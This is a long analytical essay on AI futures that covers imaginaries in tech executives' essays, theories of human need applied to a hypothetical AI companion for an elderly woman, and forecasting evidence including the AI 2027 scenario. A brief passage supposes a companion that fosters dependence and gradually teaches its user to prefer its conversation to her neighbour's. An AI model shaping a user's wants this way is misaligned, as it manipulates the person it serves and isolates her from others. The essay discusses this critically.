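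"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AI as the next step in history when it is the result of decisions. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei suggests that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there sooner.

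Both writers also raise risks but quickly absorb them into an optimistic story, a move Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment". Altman compares people worried about their jobs to lamplighters, whose trade nobody misses today. The last operation, "implicit indispensability", depends on what the essays leave out. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, yet each describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his.

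Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the position the two companies occupy. That goes further than two essays can support, because executives who write for the public about their industry's future may always write like this, whatever their companies make. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may have played a part, and that there is no negative case, meaning a company in the same position whose leader wrote differently. The lack of such a case makes the claim narrower and easier to defend, but also nearly impossible to test.

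Some of the readings are also ungenerous. Barkett sensibly tests whether a caveat is genuine by asking whether it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of the physical world and the need for data. With these limits in mind, he estimates that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Barkett calls the list a real analytical effort but then treats it mainly as a way of making optimism look calculated, even though it deserves more credit by Barkett's own test.

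The observations about what is missing are stronger, because any reader can check them against the essays. The essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries of AI but give them no part in deciding what it should be, and they describe no future in which different institutions lead its development. Barkett doesn't claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AI will do, and this method couldn't show that they are. The method can show a panel which alternatives it might forget to discuss after reading the essays.

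### Can any vision be an imaginary?

The concept was first applied to nuclear power and has since been used to study many other subjects. Hendriks and colleagues began with 1,823 publications that cited Jasanoff and Kim's two main works, and kept 306 journal articles, published between 2011 and 2021, that used the concept substantively. These appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which published only one. Energy was the most common subject, but the articles also covered egg donation, cattle breeding, deserts, islands and driverless cities. Fewer than ten were historical studies, which is odd for a concept meant to identify lasting commitments.

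The concept of a sociotechnical imaginary fits both cattle breeding and border control, so it may not rule much out. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (Correa da Silva, 2025) shows how loosely the term can be used. It first describes AI as a sociotechnical imaginary in the sense of scenarios that people "fabricate" to steer decisions in the interest of particular groups. A few pages later, the term means a collection of visions that a population shares and agrees on. A panel would need to deal with one group's propaganda differently from a vision that the whole population shares.

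Defenders of the concept have two replies. Hendriks and colleagues regard much of the spread as healthy, since geographers, for example, have drawn attention to how land and infrastructure limit what people imagine. But they warn that repeated, unthinking use may cut the concept off from the theory behind it. The Harvard STS Program says that good concepts are elastic but have boundaries, and "cannot be applied indiscriminately". Researchers have sometimes used the definition to rule out cases, such as the Swedish vision of carbon removal, which never caught on with the public.

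The second reply works only if researchers apply the definition. Barkett calls the two essays an "imaginary-in-formation", but almost any ambitious vision could be one. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible*, reviewed 135 abstracts and 43 articles on energy, and points out that the definition itself doesn't explain how or why a vision comes to be collectively held. Until somebody explains this, the objection is partly right, because the concept has a clear central meaning but its limits are unclear.

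### Explaining things after they happen

A second objection is that imaginaries explain outcomes only in hindsight. Suppose an analyst infers from South Korea's reactors that the country imagined "atoms for development", and then cites this imaginary to explain the reactors. The explanation is circular, and if the policy had been different, the analyst would have inferred a different imaginary.

Jasanoff and Kim can answer part of this with dates. They didn't have to infer the vision from the response to Three Mile Island, because the newspaper columns of 1947 and Park's speeches to scientists in the 1960s came well before it. But this order doesn't rule out other causes. Park ran an authoritarian state, which could ignore protest more easily than Washington could. Cheap financing may have mattered too. A 1982 article in the study's bibliography reported that American taxpayers, through the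 US Export-Import Bank, had put $2.5 billion into the sale of Westinghouse reactors to South Korea. Because the two countries also differed in wealth, political system and possession of nuclear weapons, comparing them can't show how much of the difference in their responses was due to what people imagined.

The Harvard STS Program replies that interpretive comparison aims to show how people came to see a policy as natural, and doesn't necessarily try to establish causes that hold across cases. This is a reasonable aim, but *Containing the Atom* seems to go beyond it by claiming that the two imaginaries have "underwritten" very different responses, which sounds a lot like a claim about causes. Researchers could do better by describing an imaginary before a decision is due and stating which outcome would count against their account.

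For a panel, this objection matters less than the first. The economist and the geriatrician need to know that they are making an assumption and that other people don't share it, but not whether it caused their country's past policy.

### What this asks of a panel

All four of Mrs Novak's worlds include an AI companion. The ministry asked what it should do about AI companions, so the panel argued about visits and data and never described a 2040 in which she didn't have one. Even the option that did best, the guaranteed weekly visit, included a companion. An STS scholar would have asked the panel to examine the ministry's question before choosing any axes.

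Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer (2026), in *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, list what a careful study of an AI imaginary should record: who is promoting the future, which aspect of AI it involves, why it is supposed to be desirable, when and where it is supposed to arrive, how certain it sounds, and whom it would affect. A panel could check the documents it receives against this list. For the companion, the promoters might include a manufacturer and an insurer, and the people affected might include carers whose hours would shrink. The panel could then look at how another country cares for people like Mrs Novak, and at one past dispute over monitoring old people, so that it has considered the alternative even if it still recommends companions.

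Barkett wants a more formal approach, with forums where participants treat turning points in AI development as choices and companies have to present their commercial interests as such. Barkett admits that ordinary methods of public deliberation may not transfer well to AI, because even developers are unsure what their systems will be able to do.

Examining imaginaries first has drawbacks. A proper study of one can take years, while a scenario workshop takes a day or two, so most panels would get only a rough study. Finding an assumption also doesn't show that it is false. Population ageing was in all four worlds too, and it belonged there. And if the engineer's colleagues treat each of her caveats as a rhetorical move, she will probably stop offering them.

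STS scholars also have reason to doubt that even a successful workshop could produce the imaginaries Human and Watkins asked for, because people outside the workshop would still have to adopt the vision. In South Korea, 25 years passed between the newspaper's columns on rebuilding the fatherland through science and the constitutional article that committed the state to that goal.

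## The case for defining needs before imagining AI that serves them

A panel could examine its imaginaries, write good scenarios and still disagree about what Mrs Novak needs. Many people in AI, including the author Kai-Fu Lee and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, have said that AI should serve human needs. Watkins and Human (2022) call this a laudable goal in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* but point out that scholars of needs have never agreed on what needs are. In a longer article, Human and Watkins (2022) ask how anyone can expect AI to serve needs while people disagree about what counts as one.

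Watkins and Human argue that if nobody makes the concept of need precise, AI will merely help people meet their "transitory wants". A company can find out what people will buy much more easily than what they need.

### Needs, wants and satisfiers

Human and Watkins use "need" to mean whatever a system requires for its well-being or to function well. The system is usually a person, but it can be an organisation or a society. A want is something a person desires, whether or not she requires it. For example, a diabetic who refuses insulin still needs it.

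A satisfier is a thing or activity that meets a need in a given situation. Bread, rice and pizza, for example, are satisfiers for the need for nutrition. Meeting a friend can be a satisfier too. One satisfier can meet several needs, and one need may require several satisfiers.

Distinguishing needs from their satisfiers would have helped Mrs Novak's panel, which never described a future without an AI companion. "She needs a companion device" presents a satisfier as a need. If the panel had written that she needs company and someone to notice when she falls, it would have had to compare the device with other options, such as a neighbour or a daily phone call.

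AI researchers often don't distinguish needs from wants. Human and Watkins quote the hope, from a paper on conversational AI, that users will one day convey their needs to a machine as easily as to other people. That assumes people can tell their needs from their wants and put those needs into words. The philosopher Stephen McLeod has questioned whether people can know their own needs at all.

### Competing definitions

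In a later version of their article, the two list seven definitions. The philosopher David Wiggins defines needs as things without which a person will be seriously harmed or live a vitally impaired life. The social policy scholar Ian Gough calls them goals that people believe to be universalisable, meaning that they apply to everyone in every culture. A definition from adult education describes objective deficiencies that a person may or may not recognise. Specialists in needs assessment speak of a measured discrepancy between the current state and the desired one, or more briefly of "gaps in results". The political theorist Lawrence Hamilton includes both the necessary conditions and the aspirations of full human functioning. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define needs as physical or psychological nutriments that a living thing must obtain to stay healthy and grow.

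The definitions in the list disagree slightly less than they seem to. The two from needs assessment are nearly the same. The first two also belong together, since Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that needs are universal because people who don't meet them suffer serious harm. The deeper disagreement is over whether a need depends on what somebody desires. Under the gap definitions it does, since somebody has to choose the desired state, but under the harm definitions a person can have a need that nobody has noticed.

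Len Doyal and Gough (1991) worked out the harm definition most fully. *Physical Health and Autonomy*, a chapter of their book on human need, describes serious harm as a fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation. Feeling anxious or unhappy does not by itself count as serious harm. To act at all, a person must have a living body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, so they argue that physical health and autonomy are the two basic needs in every culture. Autonomy depends on a person's mental capacity, her understanding of her culture, and her opportunities to do things that matter socially.

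Health and autonomy are too abstract to plan with, so Doyal and Gough looked for features that satisfiers, the things that meet needs, share everywhere. Houses differ enormously, for example, but all must keep out the weather. From these shared features they derived eleven "intermediate needs", including clean water and nutritious food, protective housing, economic security and significant primary relationships. They left out sex because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it.

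The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef (1991) gives a different list in *Human Scale Development*, with nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He thinks they are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only their satisfiers change. He counts food and shelter, for example, as satisfiers of the need for subsistence. He admits that the evidence is too thin to be certain that needs stay constant, and thinks a need for transcendence may one day become universal.

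Max-Neef also classified satisfiers by their side effects, which is useful for thinking about technology. A "pseudo-satisfier" gives a false sense that a need has been met, as status symbols do for identity. An "inhibiting" satisfier meets one need in a way that blocks others, as when an overprotective family keeps a child safe but limits her freedom. A "synergic" satisfier meets several needs together, as breastfeeding provides food, protection and affection. An AI companion could be any of the three, depending on how its makers design it and what it replaces.

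### Three instructions for one machine

According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, caregiving is often cited as one of the main purposes of intelligent machines. A machine that gives care has to act on some idea of what a person needs, even if its designers never discussed one.

Suppose Mrs Novak has given up her Thursday card game, as in the scenario, and at six o'clock one Thursday she asks the companion to stay and chat.

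A need is a gap between the current state and the desired one, so what a person needs depends on who chooses the desired state. If an old woman wants to chat and her AI companion can do that, then by this definition it should carry on. But if a ministry had chosen the desired state, and had decided that old people should go out twice a week, the companion would have to send her to a card game instead.

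Doyal and Gough's theory defines a need as whatever a person must have to avoid serious harm, such as losing the ability to take part in social life. Suppose a woman who has an AI companion stops going to a regular game with friends. If she stopped because she got lost on the way home, the companion should find someone to walk with her. If she can get there safely and simply prefers to stay in, missing a game does her no serious harm, and the companion can leave her alone.

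**A need is something a person requires for psychological growth.** Ryan and Deci's theory names three: autonomy, competence and relatedness. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) proposes asking whether a relationship with an AI supports or undermines these needs. To support Mrs Novak's competence, the companion should do less for her. It might let her find her neighbour's number and call him herself, even though this takes ten minutes and she would rather the companion did it.

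A card game with a friend who walks Mrs Novak home might satisfy all three instructions. But depending on the definition, the engineer would have to record what she asks for, how well she can get about, or how much she still does unaided. Once the ministry has bought 50,000 devices that record only users' requests, it will find it hard to switch to another definition.

### Needs for, through, by and with AI

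Human and Watkins do not choose a definition. They sort the work that remains by the part that needs play in it:

- Needs *for* AI are what developers must understand about needs in order to build a system, such as what the companion should know about an 83-year-old with a failing memory.
- Needs *through* AI are what people learn about needs while they build it. The panel's argument about whether a visit delivers care or is part of the care would be an example.
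- Needs *by* AI concern the use of AI to identify needs and match them with satisfiers. In "needs-mining", for instance, software searches social media posts for signs of what users need.
- Needs *with* AI, which they added later, are the needs that arise as people live alongside AI. Mrs Novak may stop keeping track of her pills because the companion does it for her, and then be unable to manage without it.

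Human and Watkins accept that the categories overlap, but the categories still distinguish tasks that people tend to treat as one. For example, a team can be good at mining data for needs without having decided which of those needs its product should meet.

They also place AI systems on a range from "needs-blind" systems, which disregard needs in their design or operation, to "needs-based" systems, which make needs the central consideration. "Needs-aware" covers everything except the needs-blind end, so a developer who considered one need, once, in a design document could claim the label.

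Their most concrete technical suggestion is to add tests of necessity and sufficiency to machine learning, using work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An ordinary learning system might find that old people with frequent visitors stay healthier. Pearl's "probability of necessity" is the chance that someone who had visitors and stayed healthy would have become ill without them. His "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that someone who had no visitors and became ill would have stayed healthy with them. These probabilities are much closer than a correlation to what people mean by a need. However, estimating either one requires assumptions about cause and effect that records of visits may not support. Somebody must also choose the outcome first, since visits may be necessary for someone's happiness but not for their survival.

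### What imaginaries contribute

Human and Watkins think that imaginaries drive what people build. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have shaped how the public sees AI, and they believe a growing expectation that AI will satisfy needs is already changing what people demand of it. They call this expectation an emerging sociotechnical imaginary. But their main examples are two prominent authors, Lee and Shneiderman, whose views can't show what a whole society believes. "Vanguard vision" would be a safer term here too.

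They want the imaginaries that experts and developers construct together to be hopeful without being naive. They also warn that the future will not turn out as anyone imagines it, so "we should not be deceived by our imaginaries" into forgetting how little we know. Partly for this reason, they say calling for slower development sometimes seems wise.

They give no procedure for this joint construction, but Max-Neef had already designed one that would suit them. In his two-day workshop, about fifty people work with a grid that crosses his nine needs with four headings (being, having, doing and interacting), making 36 cells. Five groups of ten first fill the cells with whatever stops people in their society from meeting each need. Volunteers merge the five grids overnight, and the next day small groups pick out the most damaging entries. If there is time, the participants then fill in the grid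 again for their utopia. The organisers keep the first grid out of sight, because people would otherwise write down its opposites. Finally, everyone looks for satisfiers that could lead from the first grid to the second, a kind of backcasting.

In 1987, fifty university officials and academics did the first part of this in Bogotá. They produced a list that included obedience, apathy and censorship, and concluded from it that Colombia's underlying problem was fear, whereas an outsider would probably have said violence. The participants thought the method had shown them unexpected sides of the problem. This is Max-Neef's own account, and he had no comparison group that discussed Colombia without the grid. People still use his model some 35 years after he introduced it, according to *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs* (2023).

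The workshop provides the best support for defining needs first, because a list of needs makes people consider parts of life they might otherwise forget. Mrs Novak's panel talked a great deal about her safety and companionship but never asked what she might still want to create, although creation is one of Max-Neef's nine fundamental needs.

### Can anyone measure needs without imposing them?

Max-Neef chose the needs listed in the matrix's rows before the participants in Bogotá filled in its cells. Every attempt to measure needs has some version of this problem.

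Human and Watkins sharply criticise developers who expect to recognise other people's needs through conversation or observation. They say development economists tried much the same approach in the poorest countries and it didn't work. They want needs to be measured systematically instead, which can include interviews and need not produce numbers. But needs-mining from social media posts seems to repeat the developers' mistake on a larger scale, because the posts mostly record what people say they want.

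Gough argues that a rational policy has to combine scientists' knowledge of what generally keeps people healthy and able to act with the knowledge that the people concerned have of their own lives. He thinks this answers the charge of paternalism, but it does so only partly, because he allows compromise over satisfiers but not over the general character of basic needs. Old people could help decide whether a device or a day centre should provide companionship, but they couldn't decide that autonomy is not a basic need.

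A theorist can avoid imposing much by keeping the list of needs very general. But Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, argues that the more a theory confines itself to basic goals, the less it will offend relativists and the less it can help anyone make policy. Mrs Novak's panel would quickly agree that she needs health and autonomy, but it would still be arguing about whether the companion should report her fall.

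Researchers have tried to involve users earlier. *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, by Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, examines AI that helps people communicate. The researchers interviewed 14 certified trainers in Nonviolent Communication, a method for resolving conflicts by identifying needs, and 13 ordinary users kept diaries and helped with the design. Despite the users' contributions, the framework still builds on the principles the trainers teach.

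Experts probably can't define people's needs without imposing something of their own, if only the categories. They can realistically aim to impose little and admit what they do impose. A short list of needs is still better than an engineer's unstated guess, because people can argue with the list.

### When AI changes what people need

Human and Watkins believe that people and AI co-produce needs, but this view could undermine their own standard. If an AI companion makes Mrs Novak dependent on it and then satisfies that dependence well, its maker could claim to be serving a need.

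Max-Neef and Gough can answer this argument because they hold that basic needs stay the same while satisfiers change. Mrs Novak's need is for health, and the companion has become the only satisfier that works for her. That is a reason to worry about the companion and to ask whether it has displaced other satisfiers, such as a pill box she could manage herself. Human and Watkins can't give this answer so easily, since they allow that needs themselves may change substantially. They would do better to adopt the stricter theory on this point.

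Preferences are even more vulnerable to influence from the system meant to serve them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. If the companion slowly taught Mrs Novak to prefer its conversation to her neighbour's, it would meet that standard, whereas an assessment based on a theory of needs would at least include the relationship she had lost.

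### Preferences, rights and capabilities

Developers nevertheless rely heavily on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This has the advantage that nobody has to decide for Mrs Novak what is good for her. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on alignment, objects that even coherent human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and argues that AI should follow people's aspirations instead, for instance by being "honest rather than validating". But people's aspirations differ too, and someone still has to decide which ones count.

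The difficulty remains if we switch from preferences to "human values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 papers on alignment and finds that the field still under-examines what human values are and whose should count. Watkins and Human's complaint about needs therefore also applies to values, the main alternative.

Rights have the advantage that courts can enforce them. Human and Watkins hope that needs will one day have a place similar to that of rights in how people think about technology. A right to privacy could stop an insurer from secretly recording Mrs Novak, but it wouldn't determine what the companion should do on a Thursday evening. Gough tries to derive rights from needs. He argues that a society that gives someone duties must ensure that she can perform them, so she is entitled to have her basic needs met. This argument fits Mrs Novak badly, because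 as her memory fails she will be able to perform fewer duties, while her needs will grow.

The strongest rival is the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is something a person is able to do or be, whether or not she chooses to. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well fed. On this approach, the companion should make sure Mrs Novak can go to her card game, then respect her decision to stay at home. Gough concedes that his theory underplays this distinction and that adopting the distinction would reduce the remaining charges of paternalism.

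Using capabilities instead of needs doesn't remove the problem of definition. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which overlap considerably with Doyal and Gough's needs, whereas Sen has never made a list and relies on public deliberation. Capabilities also work best for people who can choose. When Mrs Novak can't, somebody has to judge what she requires. A sensible designer would work from capabilities but switch to needs whenever Mrs Novak can't decide for herself.

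### What has followed since 2022

George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2022) announced Watkins and Human's editorial on 29 June. The editorial asked other disciplines to reply, and the longer article called for a lasting community of needs scholars and AI developers. There is little sign that this community has formed. Researchers who write about AI and needs mostly start from the theory familiar in their own field. *On the relevance of Maslow's need theory* (2025), for example, proposes using Abraham Maslow's theory of human needs to guide the creation and governance of AI, while Wolfe and colleagues start from Nonviolent Communication.

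Recent writing can still use the word "needs" as loosely as older work did. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes its field as a philosophy focused on human needs. Its historical comparison rates those needs as "not satisfied" by earlier AI and credits recent AI with beginning to deliver practical solutions to real problems, but such solutions could equally serve wants.

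In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, write about flourishing rather than needs. They compare AI safety research, which has concentrated on preventing harm, to psychology before it began to study well-being. A system that avoids every listed harm, they argue, may still do people little good. They want AI that actively supports things such as health, purpose and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, they would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. A user could authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, which they distinguish from having those goals defined or enforced for her.

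This is a better reply to the charge of paternalism than Gough's, but it doesn't resolve Mrs Novak's case. At 75, she might have told the companion to get her out of the house every Thursday, even if she objected on the day. At 83, she no longer remembers this and wants to stay in, so the companion has to go against either her earlier instruction or her present wish.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) doubt that an economy whose goal is endless growth will produce AI aligned with wellbeing, particularly while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. They propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means aiming for enough rather than as much as possible. Human and Watkins had earlier made a similar point about the economy more briefly, warning that existing institutions tend to create "wants-serving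 machinery" and that changing the technology alone would not reverse this.

Theories of need have long confused having enough with flourishing. The development scholar Des Gasper criticised Doyal and Gough for deriving needs from the avoidance of serious harm and then extending them to cover human liberation. He recommended a narrow concept for setting minimum standards and a broader one for describing a good life, and Gough accepted much of the criticism. The same division would suit AI. A ministry could require every companion to protect a short list of needs, and let Mrs Novak define flourishing for herself for as long as she can explain what she means by it.

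Satisficing fits needs better than wants, because a person can have enough food or enough company, while her wants may have no limit. An AI companion designed to provide enough company would end the conversation at some point in the evening, so a manufacturer that charges by the hour would have little reason to build it.

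## The case for forecasts over stories

Mrs Novak's panel described four worlds without asking how likely each was. Forecasting researchers, who study how well people estimate the chances of future events, would consider this the main flaw in its work. A ministry with a limited budget needs to know whether insurers will probably end up controlling what companions report. These researchers think stories make that likelihood harder to judge, because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true.

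### Why detail misleads

The description "an insurer controls the companion and cuts the carer's visits" can't be more probable than "an insurer controls the companion", because every future that fits the first description also fits the second. People who rate the longer description as more probable commit the "conjunction fallacy".

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, whose 1983 paper made the conjunction fallacy famous, tested professional forecasters as well as students. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average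 estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so adding a cause more than tripled the estimate. In a second pair of questions, the average estimate was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. The people who saw the short version may have rated the suspension too low because they didn't think of Poland. If so, the story helped the other group avoid an oversight. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth.

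Another of their experiments helps to explain the effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58 percent chose it. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29 percent of another group made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both happening. This is a problem for scenario writers, whose work is largely to show how one thing leads to another.

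The fallacy gets worse as stories get longer. Suppose the panel turns its bleakest world into six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Companions become good enough to keep an old person company | 80% |
| Insurers start paying for them | 64% |
| Insurers gain control of what they report | 51% |
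| Insurers use the reports to cut carers' visits | 41% |
| Families and neighbours visit less too | 33% |
| Some users with failing memories take the voice for a relative's | 26% |

If a story has six steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole story is only about 26 percent likely. A reader who finds each step plausible may believe the whole story, although there is a 74 percent chance that at least one step is wrong. For the whole story to be 80 percent likely, each step would have to be about 96 percent likely.

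A 26 percent chance is still large enough for a ministry to prepare for, and the story may be more likely than any other of the same length. The last step could also happen without the others, since a confused user might mistake the voice for her sister's even if she had bought the device herself. But the ministry shouldn't plan as if the story were certain to come true.

### What happened when experts wrote more stories

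Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, had some of the experts write several stories to test whether this would keep them from believing one too readily. He reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts in the wider project barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. But "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes ought to be good at imagining several futures.

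In one exercise, Tetlock asked the experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possibilities into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. When the experts gave each branch its own probability, the total rose to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes.

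This could happen to Mrs Novak's panel. If the experts discussed her worlds one at a time and gave them chances of 40, 45, 35 and 38 percent, each number would sound reasonable, but the total would be 158 percent. Tetlock's experts then adjusted their figures to add up to 100 percent, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to about the hedgehogs' level. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to Caplan, the exercises led people to assign higher probabilities to events that never happened, and the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to this.

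The results on accuracy need some caution because Canada stayed together. Any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously was bound to make their forecasts look worse, though it might have made them look better if Quebec had left. The totals are stronger evidence, since probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens to Canada.

### Experiments that are kinder to scenarios

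Tetlock used stories to produce probabilities, but most planners use them for other purposes. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have spent time on a method may well think it helped.

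Other results are also modestly favourable. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who imagined several futures were better at abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. In *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, engineers and students weighed a technology's environmental benefits against its costs. Scenarios improved six of seven questionnaire measures of how well they decided, though the effect was small.

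Scenarios worsened decisions in an experiment that had a right answer. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, had people forecast demand for a product and decide how much to make. People who read scenarios about the product's prospects along with its past sales made production decisions further from the best possible ones than people who saw only past sales. Pessimistic scenarios may also fail to affect predictions. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked people to imagine a task going badly before predicting when they would finish it. This changed neither their predictions nor their accuracy, and participants found the pessimistic scenarios less plausible than the optimistic ones.

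The best field evidence comes from American freight planning. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three workshops in which company executives, officials and other specialists assessed real investments in ports, roads and railways over a 30-year horizon. In one earlier experiment, scenarios had made business students less confident in their estimates, while in another they had made psychology students more confident. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence. In the second workshop, experts revised 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence was 81.1 percent before using the scenarios and 81.4 percent after.

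The third workshop produced a clearer shift. Its 27 experts recommended strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. After working with several scenarios, they chose the least flexible strategy 50 percent of the time, down from 65 percent. Support for one of the more flexible strategies nearly doubled, from 12 to 23 percent. Practitioners would say scenarios are meant to produce this kind of shift. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of good discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Also, nobody knows whether the flexible strategies will turn out better.

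### AI 2027, a story made from forecasts

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is meant to be both a story and a forecast. Published in April 2025, it describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, leading a race in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The team said their goal was "predictive accuracy", so this is a predictive scenario in Börjeson's terms.

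The team extrapolated trends and wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and started over. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a developing situation, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The first ending was a disastrous race. The team later used roughly the same premises to write a more hopeful ending, in which development slows down.

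By the arithmetic above, a story as detailed as *AI 2027* was almost certain to be wrong as a whole, and its team knew it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they tried to give the most likely version of the big points, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they thought were individually unlikely, including what exactly the AI's goals would be. It therefore makes more sense to judge *AI 2027* claim by claim than as a single prediction.

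Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that progress on their quantitative predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The overall figure depends on the averaging method, since counting each prediction separately in February gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Although they assessed their own work, they published every item, so a sceptic can redo the calculations.

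Two of these items allow a rough comparison with forecasters who gave numbers without a story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, *AI 2027* predicted that the best system would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. Respondents to a forecasting survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year, when the result was 81 percent. *AI 2027* did well on revenue, predicting that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year; OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey respondents predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Two items are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that writing a story made the team's forecasts less accurate than other people's.

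The forecasts of AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, have since moved in both directions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much bigger change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would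 arrive before 2029.

This result is embarrassing for anyone who prefers models to stories. Less than three months earlier, the group's forecasting model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The story from April 2025 had come closer, though perhaps by luck, since a story about fast progress will beat a cautious model whenever progress is fast. METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The model had the advantage of giving a probability, so its makers could tell how badly it had missed and start looking for the mistake. They could check the story only because they had put dates and quantities in it, which most workshop scenarios lack.

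### "Our scenarios are not predictions"

Most scenario practitioners would say that none of this applies to them. The Centre for Future Generations calls its AI scenarios "not predictive". An explorative scenario shows what can happen, so being improbable is not a flaw. The engineer and the geriatrician learned something useful when they discovered that nobody had arranged for anyone to go to Mrs Novak's flat, however unlikely that particular morning was. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object only to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

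It is a good reply as long as the decision doesn't depend on which world is coming. The panel could recommend the guaranteed weekly visit without knowing that, but giving a companion to everyone over 80 helps in some worlds and does damage in others. To decide on the companions, the ministry has to judge how likely each world is, and if it won't do so openly, the most vivid story will probably get the most weight. Practitioners also judge probability roughly when they discard combinations as implausible, as the centre did.

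The reply also assumes that readers can distinguish a possible future from an expected one, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. In the first two freight workshops, Phadnis and colleagues assigned each expert to one scenario at random, balancing the groups by type of employer. After working through the scenario, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment in reality. In the port workshop, 63 percent of the changes of mind about investments that looked useful in the expert's scenario were favourable, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. For investments that looked wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 percent overall. The scenario affected the experts' advice about real investments even though it had been assigned at random. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average.

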